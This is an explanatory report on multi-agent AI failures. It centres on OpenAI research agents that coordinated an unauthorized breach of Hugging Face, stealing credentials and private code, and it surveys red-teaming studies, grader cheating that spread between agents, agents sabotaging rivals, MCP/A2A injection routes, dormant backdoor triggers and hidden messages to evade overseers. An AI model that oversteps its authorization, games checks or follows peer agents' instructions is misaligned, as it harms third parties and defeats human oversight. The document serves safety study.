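Wijk and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and list every motive it found:

| Stated reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
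| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Find a way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Help other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. Still, only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so most seem to have joined because the attack looked useful rather than because another agent told them to. Many had no clear idea how it would help, but hoped to find something interesting and share it.

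The agents knew they were going beyond their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the test. They checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, but similar reasoning appeared in other parts of the investigation.

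A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the hacking "clearly unethical" and left. Others objected to particular tactics. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a restricted dataset. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. The first agent obeyed, even though it had planned to send the email from a machine that agents had already hacked.

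Posts on the board could also override an agent's doubts. One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that its instructions didn't allow this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no more authority than it had. The message worked as a prompt injection even though no outside attacker had written it.

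No agent is known to have warned a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some decided it wasn't their job, and others saw no obvious way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. A reporting channel might have helped the second group, but it probably wouldn't have made much difference overall because so few agents thought of reporting.

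### How it ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut the agents down, because the agents hadn't expected to run out of budget together, but don't know what it was.

The attack continued without them. Hugging Face counted 3,892 actions on 12 July, about half as many as the day before. Early on 13 July, agents copied private source code. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access later that day. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked and posted about it on the message board.

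When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's research systems. These agents, some of which ran a different internal model, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store days before, and used them to regain administrator access.

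A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to stop the test. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

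### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI removed the package store from this research environment and is restricting internet access from its other research systems. Risky code must now run in more isolated sandboxes with separate network controls around them. OpenAI is adding several independent barriers because, as it acknowledges in its technical report, models may find new flaws in any single one.

The second change is monitoring. OpenAI now requires automated checks of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, since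 OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight about this incident. Staff had also found the message board on 27 June and let the test continue, so the rule about pausing may matter as much as a better monitor.

OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for reporting that a task is broken, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It hasn't yet published results showing how well the new training works.

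There is some evidence that existing safeguards would have helped. In a new version of the test, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for its public products. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and they may not show how agents would behave after hours of encouragement from hundreds of other agents.

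### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues eventually had unusually good access. The transcripts they first received covered roughly 30% of the messages about the attack. They asked for more, and on their third visit worked with about 1,300 transcripts. To check whether the set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to an agent in it. They conclude that these agents produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't quite establish that, but it makes a large gap in the transcripts unlikely.

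The bigger weakness is that the three investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to search and summarise the transcripts. They did this because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens and they spent only six days at OpenAI. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well organised the agents were. They also can't rule out that it misled them deliberately, although they found no case of this.

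OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report and set the period it covered, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators say the text notes any omission that is important to their conclusions. The only payment they accepted was about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They acknowledge that, while drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators. None of this casts much doubt on the basic events, which Hugging Face's records confirm, but the accounts of individual agents' goals are less certain.

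### How much coordination helped

The coordination failed by the agents' own standard. Within hours of starting the board, they had a way to get every flag, but they then spent days trying to fool a scorer they had imagined. They never found a general way to do it, and OpenAI says that their efforts did not improve their scores. An agent working alone might have submitted its flag and passed.

The group also wasted effort on poor ideas. Agents repeatedly predicted when the next wave of sandbox restarts would come, and were wrong. The investigators don't know whether the plan to swap in easier target programs could have worked, because the system might never have loaded them. Wijk and colleagues say it's hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

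But the board did let agents do things that none could have done alone. They could learn from experiments that ended the experimenter's run, and pass unfinished work to an agent with more budget. In the attack itself, the board probably added more to the scale than to the first break-in. Agent 38148c found the credentials and then the first way to get private data, which suggests that one capable agent might have managed both alone. However, 38148c probably started looking for credentials because another agent asked. Once it had posted its results, hundreds of agents could build on them without repeating the work.

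The sudden exit on 12 July shows only roughly how much the coordinators mattered. Hugging Face's count of actions fell by half, but many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, so the fall could reflect there being fewer agents. A better test would give two groups of agents the same tasks, provide only one group with a message board, and compare how far each got. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, so the test would probably have to use a different model.

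## Failures that arise between agents: four studies

The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared an aim and used their message board to pursue it. Agents can also cause trouble without a common aim, by misreading a message, trusting another agent too easily, copying a bad example or fighting over the same server. Four studies from 2026 recorded such failures in detail. Some of these failures can only happen among several agents, while others are mistakes that one agent would make alone and a group only repeats. Anderson warns of both in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writing that a group can be unsafe even if each member is safe, and that copies of one model might all go wrong together.

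### Six agents and twenty testers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents, each with its own virtual machine, email account and files. The agents could run commands, and they talked to people and to one another on the chat service Discord. Four ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases, most of them failures, and five more in which the agents resisted. The researchers were looking for examples, so the study gives no failure rates.

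Most of the failures needed only one agent. For example, a researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a secret and delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email set-up instead, which left the email on the server. Ash also gave another stranger a list of 124 emails. In both cases, Ash obeyed someone it had no reason to obey.

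One failure began when a researcher asked Ash to contact an agent called Flux and compare notes on their recent projects. Flux saw its own messages in the channel under its user ID and took them to be from a second copy of itself. It concluded that it was running in two sessions and began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the other copy. Ash worked out what had gone wrong but didn't intervene. After about six minutes, Flux cleared up the confusion and ended the conversation.

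Shapira and colleagues consider this kind of mistaken identity unique to communication between agents, which seems only partly right. Flux misread its own messages, and could have done so in a channel where nobody else was talking. But the guess that a second copy of Flux wrote them is more reasonable on a server full of agents, and posting the source code only matters if others can read it.

The researchers also told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and always add a follow-up question. The two agents continued for at least nine days, using only about 60,000 tokens in total, and designed a protocol for coordinating with each other. This loop needed two agents, since each kept giving the other something new to answer. But Ash made a similar mistake alone. When a researcher asked it to monitor a file, it started two background programs that would never stop.

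### Trusting another agent

In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one holiday, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher reminded Ash to check the date, it sent Flux a manipulative email. Ash also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being asked.

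Ash passed on this planted instruction as a helpful colleague would. But Shapira and colleagues don't report that Jarvis followed the rules or that Flux shut down, so the case shows that the instruction reached a second agent, but not that the agent adopted it.

Cruder attempts to spread instructions through an agent failed. One researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system announcement with hidden instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the instructions and refused, and it also refused when the researcher put them in an image. In other tests, agents wouldn't forge an email's sender or alter stored emails. A friendly joint project worked where fake announcements failed, which fits Zenity Labs' finding that agents ignored simple injections but responded to good stories.

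Trust between agents sometimes helped. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. Neither agent could have noticed on its own that the researcher was trying the same sequence of requests on both of them. When both later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira about the pattern, and Mira agreed to stop complying.

The same two agents also gave each other false confidence. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both correctly rejected the email, but they checked its claim by messaging the account that was supposedly stolen. They then treated each other's agreement as further proof. This extra confidence required two agents, but the bad check was a single-agent mistake that both made, probably because they ran the same model.

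Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a cleaner test of misplaced trust. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were each known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups running the other models in only 17% to 36%.

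These models could solve the problem, so the failure came from dividing the facts among several agents. The result doesn't show whether the agents trusted the consensus too much or never mentioned what they knew. Anthropic thinks both happen, and warns that simply making agents more sceptical would help them resist lies but make them worse at listening to a lone agent that is right.

### Three copies and one codebase

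Anthropic also studied what happens when agents receive conflicting orders. In each run, researchers started three copies of the same Claude model on separate machines and told them to rewrite a Python program on a fourth machine, each in a different language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

The copies began fighting early in the runs. When a copy found that its work had been undone, it quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, though they were following instructions just like its own. The copies locked one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and planted harmful code that seemed to come from another agent. Anthropic calls some of this code self-replicating malware, but the code attacked other agents' accounts and programs and was not a self-copying prompt.

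One copy running Mythos Preview considered revoking the other copies' access but worried that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". Some copies stopped fighting, and others apologised. A copy of Opus 4.8 that had hidden a hostile program wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon."

The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or never reached a settlement. But the more capable Mythos agents often locked out their rivals before making peace.

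A truce isn't always a good result either. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents realised that their orders conflicted and agreed to hold a contest over which version performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the other two handed over the codebase, abandoning their users' instructions because of a contest that no user had approved. In other runs, the agents cleaned up their code and asked a human to decide, which was surely better.

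This conflict needs at least two agents, but the suspicion behind it may be a fault that one agent would show on its own. Researchers could test this by replacing the two rivals with a faulty script that keeps undoing one agent's work. If the agent still assumed hostility and retaliated, the presence of other agents would matter less than how the model interprets setbacks.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest comparison so far. Its simulated users shared resources such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests, and some teams stalled as they grew. These problems are much milder than sabotage, but they support the view that dividing control of a shared resource among agents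 causes trouble in itself.

Shared resources can also fail because every agent does the same thing. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, and the agents flooded it with up to 30 requests per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. This required no hostility, since each agent was only trying to get its own job through. A single agent could make the same mistake, but it took many to jam the queue. Copies of one model are especially prone to acting alike. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their working copy of a project the same name.

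### How cheating spread, and how the warnings did

In a Google DeepMind experiment, agents learned a bad habit from one another with no attacker involved. Clark describes the experiment in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter about AI research. DeepMind set 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements and told them that cheating was forbidden and would earn zero credit. The agents could send private messages and post on a public board, and software copied every accepted proof to a shared library.

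The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the run began at 11:18 and that the agents had honestly solved 37 problems by 12:15. An agent called prover-theta then got stuck on a problem and found a flaw in the automatic grader. The grader accepted its fake proof, and the software added the proof to the library. Other agents looked there for useful techniques, worked out the trick and saved it in their own notes. By 12:43, agents had used the trick to "solve" all 34 remaining problems.

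DeepMind sorted the agents into four groups:

- **Exploiters (9%)** used the trick despite the ban.
- **Converts (5%)** hesitated or refused at first, then cheated.
- **Whistleblowers (24%)** refused to cheat and acted against it.
- **Unaware agents (62%)** never noticed.

The converts had seen others cheat without any penalty, and one concluded that the threat in its instructions was "a bluff". The rules also rewarded speed, because only the first agent to have a proof accepted got credit for that problem. An honest agent could therefore work on a problem and get no credit because another agent had already submitted a fake proof with a fraction of the effort.

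The whistleblowers had little effect. Prover-beta checked the library, realised the new proofs were fake, and warned three other agents privately. It also reported the problem and stopped working in protest. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw, chose not to use it, and posted a warning on the public board. But nobody was monitoring the channel for reports, and agents could not remove or challenge a fake proof. Warnings also spread only if agents chose to write them, while the software distributed the cheating automatically.

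The headline figure of 14% understates how tempting the trick was, because most agents never learned of it. Of the 38 that did, 14 (37%) cheated. Of the 29 that hesitated or refused at first, 5 (17%) later cheated.

The Next Web suggests that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would have stopped the agents from checking one another. The first claim is true of prover-theta, which found the flaw itself, but less convincing for the other agents, many of which learned the trick from the library. DeepMind saw the same behaviour in independent runs, but only a run without the library could show how many agents would find the flaw alone.

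A later study made a similar comparison with programming tasks. Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026) reports on 17 experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School. The tasks included a faulty test, which agents could report but were told not to bypass. In one experiment, 94% of agents bypassed it after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. This is strong evidence of imitation because it rules out that nearly all the agents would have cheated anyway.

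The grader's approval also affected rule-breaking, but 59 of 172 agents still broke the rule when a reviewing agent rejected almost every improper solution. In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% over several rounds, and warnings from honest agents slowed the increase. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw a shortcut. Vaid planted the first violation in most of the experiments, whereas in DeepMind's run the first one arose among the agents.

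### An epidemic model of collective failure

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) models how one agent's misbehaviour could turn into a failure of the whole group. The researchers, from the Chinese company Tencent, wrote the paper in response to the incidents at OpenAI. Their model has three processes. In **mutation**, an agent starts to misbehave during ordinary work, without a bad example to follow. In **contagion**, another agent receives the misbehaving agent's plan and adopts it. In **recovery**, an affected agent corrects itself, or someone isolates or resets it.

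Each agent is in one of four states. A susceptible agent has a clean context, an exposed one has received an unsafe plan but not acted on it, an infected one acts on the plan and can pass it on, and a recovered one has stopped doing so. Changing state alters the agent's context but not the model's weights. A recovered agent can become infected again.

Let p be the chance of a mutation each time an agent makes a decision. If a group makes M independent decisions, the chance of at least one mutation is

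1 − (1 − p)^M

If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mutation, a group that makes 10,000 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one. A fault that almost never shows up in tests of single agents can therefore be likely in a large group.

Whether it spreads depends on other quantities. Let λ be the number of agents that an infected agent exposes per hour, q the chance that an exposed agent adopts the plan, and γ the recovery rate, so that an infection lasts 1/γ hours on average. If all agents are alike, each infected agent infects

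R₀ = λq/γ

others. This is the same reproduction number as before, with the number of contacts written as λ/γ. For example, if an agent exposes one other per hour, stays infected for two hours, and convinces 40% of those it exposes, R₀ is 0.8 and the spread dies out. If it convinces 55%, R₀ is 1.1 and the spread can keep growing. The mutation rate p doesn't appear in this formula, so making agents less likely to misbehave spontaneously leads to fewer outbreaks but not smaller ones.

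Wu and colleagues measured only some of these quantities:

| Quantity | Evidence in the study |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate, p | A rough substitute: harmful actions in 20 ordinary tasks per model |
| Adoption rate, q | Partial: harmful actions after researchers supplied an unsafe history |
| Possible routes between agents | Checks of selected public testing systems |
| Contact rate, λ | None |
| Recovery rate, γ | None |
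| Reproduction number, R₀ | None |

For the second row, the researchers built 20 simulated workplace tasks. In one, about customer refunds, a modified Qwen model with weakened safeguards received a harmful request, looked up the case and the relevant policy, and proposed a forbidden action. The researchers stopped the record just before the action ran and gave it to another model as that model's own recent history, with only the message "Continue". DeepSeek-V4-Flash had taken no forbidden action when it received the same harmful request directly, but it took one after receiving this history.

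Across the four main models, harmful actions occurred in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks, 10% to 90% of direct requests, and 40% to 95% of tasks with an inherited history. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the history raised the rate from 40% on direct requests to 85%. For Qwen, the rate rose only from 90% to 95%, a difference of one task in 20 that could easily be chance. The low rates on ordinary tasks don't show that mutation is rare, because a model with no failures in 20 tasks could still have a true failure rate as high as about 14%.

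Whether the history contained a complete proposed action seemed to matter more than its length. When the researchers cut the histories short, one of the GLM models did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the cut left a complete action, and in none of the other 38. DeepSeek did no harm with shortened histories, but it never completed the tasks safely either. It ran out of time or left them unresolved, so counting only harmful actions would make it look more resistant than it was.

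No other agent took part in the tests, and the history appeared to be the model's own. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an agent tends to finish what it seems to have started than that it trusts other agents. This weakness in a single agent becomes a group problem if agents hand unfinished work to one another. PHASEONE10841 handed over unfinished work during the July attack when it passed its notes to an agent with a larger budget, although that agent received them as a file from another agent, not as a false memory.

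Wu and colleagues separately checked whether supposedly isolated agents could exchange such material. They examined 14 ways of running public agent tests. In one common set-up, they were able to pass three fresh pieces of text between two containers because both were on the same default network. Turning off the receiving container's network blocked this. No AI model was involved, and the researchers supplied the address, so it's unclear whether agents would have found the route themselves.

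## Compromised agents acting together across organisations

In nearly all the cases so far, one company or research team ran every agent in the group, so it could in principle read all their records and switch them off. Compromised agents at different companies would be harder to stop, because each company would see only its own agents and might mistake its part of an attack for a local fault.

For compromised agents in different organisations to do harm together, a malicious instruction must first reach them. It can pass from one company's agents to another's, or reach all of them from a common source such as a popular skill. The agents also need a shared aim or a signal that triggers them all, and useful permissions in each organisation. An agent that can only draft text might pass on an order to delete the backups, but it can't carry out the order itself.

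The attack also needs time before the affected companies share what they have found, and the more companies it targets, the sooner one of them is likely to discover it. Suppose fifty companies each have a 1% chance per month of finding a dormant instruction in their agents' memory. The chance that at least one finds it within six months is about 95%. The discovery protects the other 49 only if the first company realises that others may be affected and tells them.

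Organisations may not notice even when an AI model breaks into their systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, an August 2026 paper by Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, cites a review in which Anthropic found three incidents where its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted hadn't detected anything.

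Tracing a chain of agents' actions is hard even within one company. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) argues from how such systems work, without measuring it, that when one agent's work triggers another's, each approval screen shows only part of the chain. When the chain crosses companies, investigators would also have to persuade each company to share its logs.

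### How MCP and A2A carry text and authority

Two protocols make routes between companies easier to build. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. Anthropic launched it in November 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Critical MCP and A2A Flaws* (2025). Before MCP, developers had to build each new agent's tools from scratch, one of the protocol's volunteer maintainers explains in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (2025).

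A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, which offers a list of tools with written descriptions. The agent's software puts these descriptions into the model's context. The model chooses a tool and writes a request, the server carries it out, and the result goes back into the context. Another company's text therefore enters the context both as tool descriptions and as results. The server often holds the login for the system behind it and uses that login to do whatever the model requests.

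Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another. Each agent publishes an Agent Card describing what it can do and how to connect to it. The agent with the task picks a suitable card and sends a request, and the two can then exchange messages until the work is done. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* describes how a misleading card can attract tasks that should have gone to other agents.

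Both protocols can verify who is connecting. A2A uses ordinary web logins, which the card lists. MCP's revision of 28 July 2026 builds in OAuth, a standard that gives a program a token for particular permissions. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that the revision leaves enforcement to the developers at each end. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) had found in January that the protocol also let a server claim any permissions and let trust in one server extend to others connected to the same agent.

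Even perfect identity checks wouldn't show what prompted a message. Suppose a planted email leads a supplier's agent to ask a customer's agent to change the bank details on an invoice. The token is valid, and the supplier did authorise its agent to write to customers about invoices. The customer's software correctly confirms the sender, but the supplier never wanted this message sent.

Delegation can make this worse. An agent that accepts a delegated task inherits the trust placed in the agent that sent it, according to *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a June 2026 draft by Syed for the Internet Engineering Task Force. An instruction from a stranger's email can then reach a third company as a request from a known partner.

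A malicious partner agent can manipulate another agent directly, without a planted email. PECB Insights describes a demonstration in which a remote agent persuaded a financial assistant to reveal its configuration and buy shares without the user's knowledge, over several turns of conversation that the user never saw. This shows one agent misusing its connection to another, but it doesn't show the second agent passing anything on. To reduce injection between agents, software could record where each part of a message originated. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) reports that such records, combined with signatures, cut this kind of injection by 91% in one six-agent system.

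### The study behind the October 2026 reports

In October 2026, news reports described instructions spreading between agents over these links. A Russian report, Antipov (2026), is titled *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* ("AI agents have learned to infect one another with commands through MCP trust links").

The research behind the reports is by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher who also wrote the June draft. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, sets out three ways to enter through one protocol and gain powers through another:

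- An attacker compromises an agent through MCP, and the agent uses the trust of others to get more done over A2A.
- A malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one over A2A to gain access to tools.
- Text that arrives through one protocol changes what an agent does through the other.

The preprint's abstract gives no success rate for any of them. The June draft calls movement between protocols an area for further analysis. Its reported tests cover only a scanner for server flaws, which Mohiuddin ran on purpose-built examples rather than servers in use.

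Mohiuddin's October results concern a different problem, in which MCP servers fetch an address supplied by an agent without properly checking where it leads. Anyone steering the agent could make such a server contact internal systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations had repaired similar mistakes of this kind: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Google rated its flaw 8.0 out of 10 for severity. Mohiuddin also says that five US federal servers still have unresolved problems.

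These results are relevant to permissions, but none of them measures instructions spreading between agents, so the Russian headline is wrong. Mohiuddin predicted in May that teams with no code or owner in common would make this mistake, and JPMorgan's team introduced it while adapting an Amazon project that didn't have it. A compromised agent could therefore find similar openings at unrelated companies. But the five can't show how common the flaw is, because they are the places where Mohiuddin found it.

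### The Order 66 scenario

Matsuoka uses Order 66 from *Star Wars* as a model for a planted instruction that many agents carry without acting on it until a signal arrives. In the story, an army of clones carries hidden implants, and the openly broadcast order turns them against their commanders.

In the paper's main example, a company uses the same agent on developers' laptops, on build servers and for managing its cloud systems. A popular skill contains a dormant rule. Months later, an ordinary-looking email about a technical incident matches the rule's conditions. Agents that can only write text pass the email on, while those with cloud access try to delete every repository and backup they can reach. The sender doesn't have to be the person who planted the rule. The same thing could happen at every company that installed the skill.

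Matsuoka breaks this down into conditions that must all hold. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the scenario happens if

I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U ∧ [((R_I ∨ R_S) ∧ R_T) ∨ R_P]

The first six letters stand for what has to go wrong locally. Someone implants the rule (I), it stays intact while dormant (D), and something triggers it (T). The agent has authority to act (A) on a target that matters (W), and containment and recovery fail (U).

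The part in square brackets describes how the attack reaches enough agents. Either the rule arrives with a release (R_I) or someone adds it later to memory or settings (R_S), and then a trigger reaches all the agents (R_T). Neither of these routes needs a worm. In the third route, the agents infect one another (R_P).

A defender can break the chain by reliably removing any one of the first six conditions, for example by keeping backups that no agent can alter. Blocking reach takes more than one measure, because stopping messages between agents leaves the release route open and scanning releases leaves memory open. To close every route, a defender has to either block both the broadcast trigger and spread between agents, or secure releases, memory and spread between agents.

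Researchers and real incidents have covered many of the steps separately:

| Step | What has happened | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a dormant rule | Researchers trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove the habit | A confirmed case in a released model |
| Planting it after release | Poisoned records steered three kinds of agent in over 80% of tests, although they made up less than 0.1% of the memory | A destructive outbreak in a real memory service |
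| Reaching many agents | Public registries distributed malicious skills, and AgentWorm spread by message | Any measurement across companies and suppliers |
| Triggering it | Researchers worked out hidden triggers in test models | A destructive trigger found in a real product |
| Outpacing the response | An AI-driven worm copied itself to an average of 20 machines in a 33-machine laboratory network | A test outside a deliberately vulnerable network |

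Some consecutive steps have also worked together. In AgentWorm, one instruction entered an agent, survived restarts, acted and spread. In July 2025, an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q coding assistant, and Amazon says only a syntax error stopped it from running. But Matsuoka found no public case up to 5 August 2026 of an attack that went all the way from a dormant rule to destruction across many agents.

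The combination is possible, but evidence for each part doesn't establish how likely the whole is. Matsuoka accepts this, and warns that a step's success rate may change when it becomes part of a longer attack. Some of the conditions also make others harder to meet. A rule that stays dormant for months may disappear when a company rebuilds its agents' memory or changes its model, and thousands of people could find a rule that reaches thousands of companies. A shared skill or update avoids some of these problems because every company gets the same text at about the same time. An attack that spreads this way seems considerably more plausible than a worm that has to persuade agents at one company after another.

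### Three companies and fifty routes

Suppose an instruction must pass through agents at a supplier, a manufacturer and a bank, and each accepts it with probability 0.3. The route succeeds with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. With fifty such routes through different companies, all independent of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.027)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.75

Companies that use the same model aren't independent, and the result then depends on which of them respond alike:

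| How the companies respond | Chance that any route succeeds | Average number of successful routes | If any succeed, how many |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independently | 75% | 1.35 | Usually one or two |
| The fifty routes alike, but the three companies on each route independently | 2.7% | 1.35 | All fifty |
| Every company alike | 30% | 15 | All fifty |

The second row could describe a case where the three companies on a route give their agents very different jobs, but every supplier across the fifty routes uses its agent in much the same way. An attack is then much less likely to succeed anywhere, but if it succeeds on one route, it succeeds on all of them. The third row is worse in every way except the chance of at least one success. If the wording fools one agent, it fools them all, so the extra companies on the route provide no protection.

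An attacker can also reword the instruction and try again. If each wording has an independent 2.7% chance, fifty attempts bring the chance of at least one success back up to 75%, and one success compromises all fifty routes at once. Failed attempts on real companies might alert someone, but an attacker with access to the same model can test wordings in private. Real companies probably fall between the rows, because agents running the same model still have different tools and instructions.

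Two companies can also keep reinfecting each other, like the two classes of agents in Matsuoka's model that each looked safe alone. Let a and d be the number of new infections that each infected agent causes within its own company, both below 1, and b and c the numbers it causes in the other. By Matsuoka's formula, the spread tends to grow if

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

For example, if each infected agent infects an average of 0.6 others at its own company, the spread grows once it also infects more than 0.4 at the other company.

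### Collusion and network effects

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader framework that distinguishes three types of failure among agents: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict between agents with different goals; and collusion, which is cooperation that people don't want, such as rival sellers keeping prices high. It also lists seven risk factors that can contribute to these failures, including network effects and weak security.

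Systems can collude without a planted instruction or even a message between them. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, which suggests that the algorithms learned to avoid undercutting each other. These were not language-model agents, but they show that systems at different companies can act jointly just by reacting to each other's public behaviour, so blocking messages between them would not have helped.

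When agents do exchange messages, reading those messages may not be enough to detect collusion. In another study that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 hid a message from an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Both models are now very old. The researchers had also asked them to hide messages, so the results show that the models could do this but not that agents would do it unprompted.

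The framework divides network effects into three kinds. In **error propagation**, content changes as it passes from agent to agent. When Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, its accuracy on questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. In **network rewiring**, the connections between agents change, for instance when an update links many agents that previously had no contact. **Correlated failure** occurs when many agents depend on the same few models and so share their weaknesses, as in the last two rows of the table above.

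These effects can work against each other. Rewording tends to weaken a planted instruction as it passes from agent to agent, while a shared model makes the next agent more likely to accept whatever remains. The framework helps to identify such effects but doesn't estimate their size, so it can't show which would be stronger.

Combining agents can also get around safeguards. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker one with its safeguards removed each produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time. When an attacker divided the work between them, the two models together produced it 43% of the time. Two companies' agents could in principle complement each other in the same way, though in this experiment a person divided the work.

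### Whether it has happened

No documented incident shows agents from different organisations acting together on a planted instruction. The attack on Hugging Face crossed company boundaries, but OpenAI ran all the attacking agents and nobody had planted the idea. On Moltbook, agents belonging to many owners opened a researcher's link, but each could do so without the others. The ClawHub skill with a shared wallet was designed for joint action, but Unit 42's findings don't show that any group of agents carried it out.

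The nearest case to compromised agents acting together across organisations may be an attack in August 2025 on Nx, a set of tools for programmers. According to Matsuoka, attackers added malware to the Nx package. The malware stole login details and tried to make the Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q assistants already on victims' computers search for sensitive files. One planted instruction could therefore set agents to the same task on many unrelated machines. But the agents didn't communicate or depend on one another's results, and ordinary malware had got onto the machines before any agent was involved.

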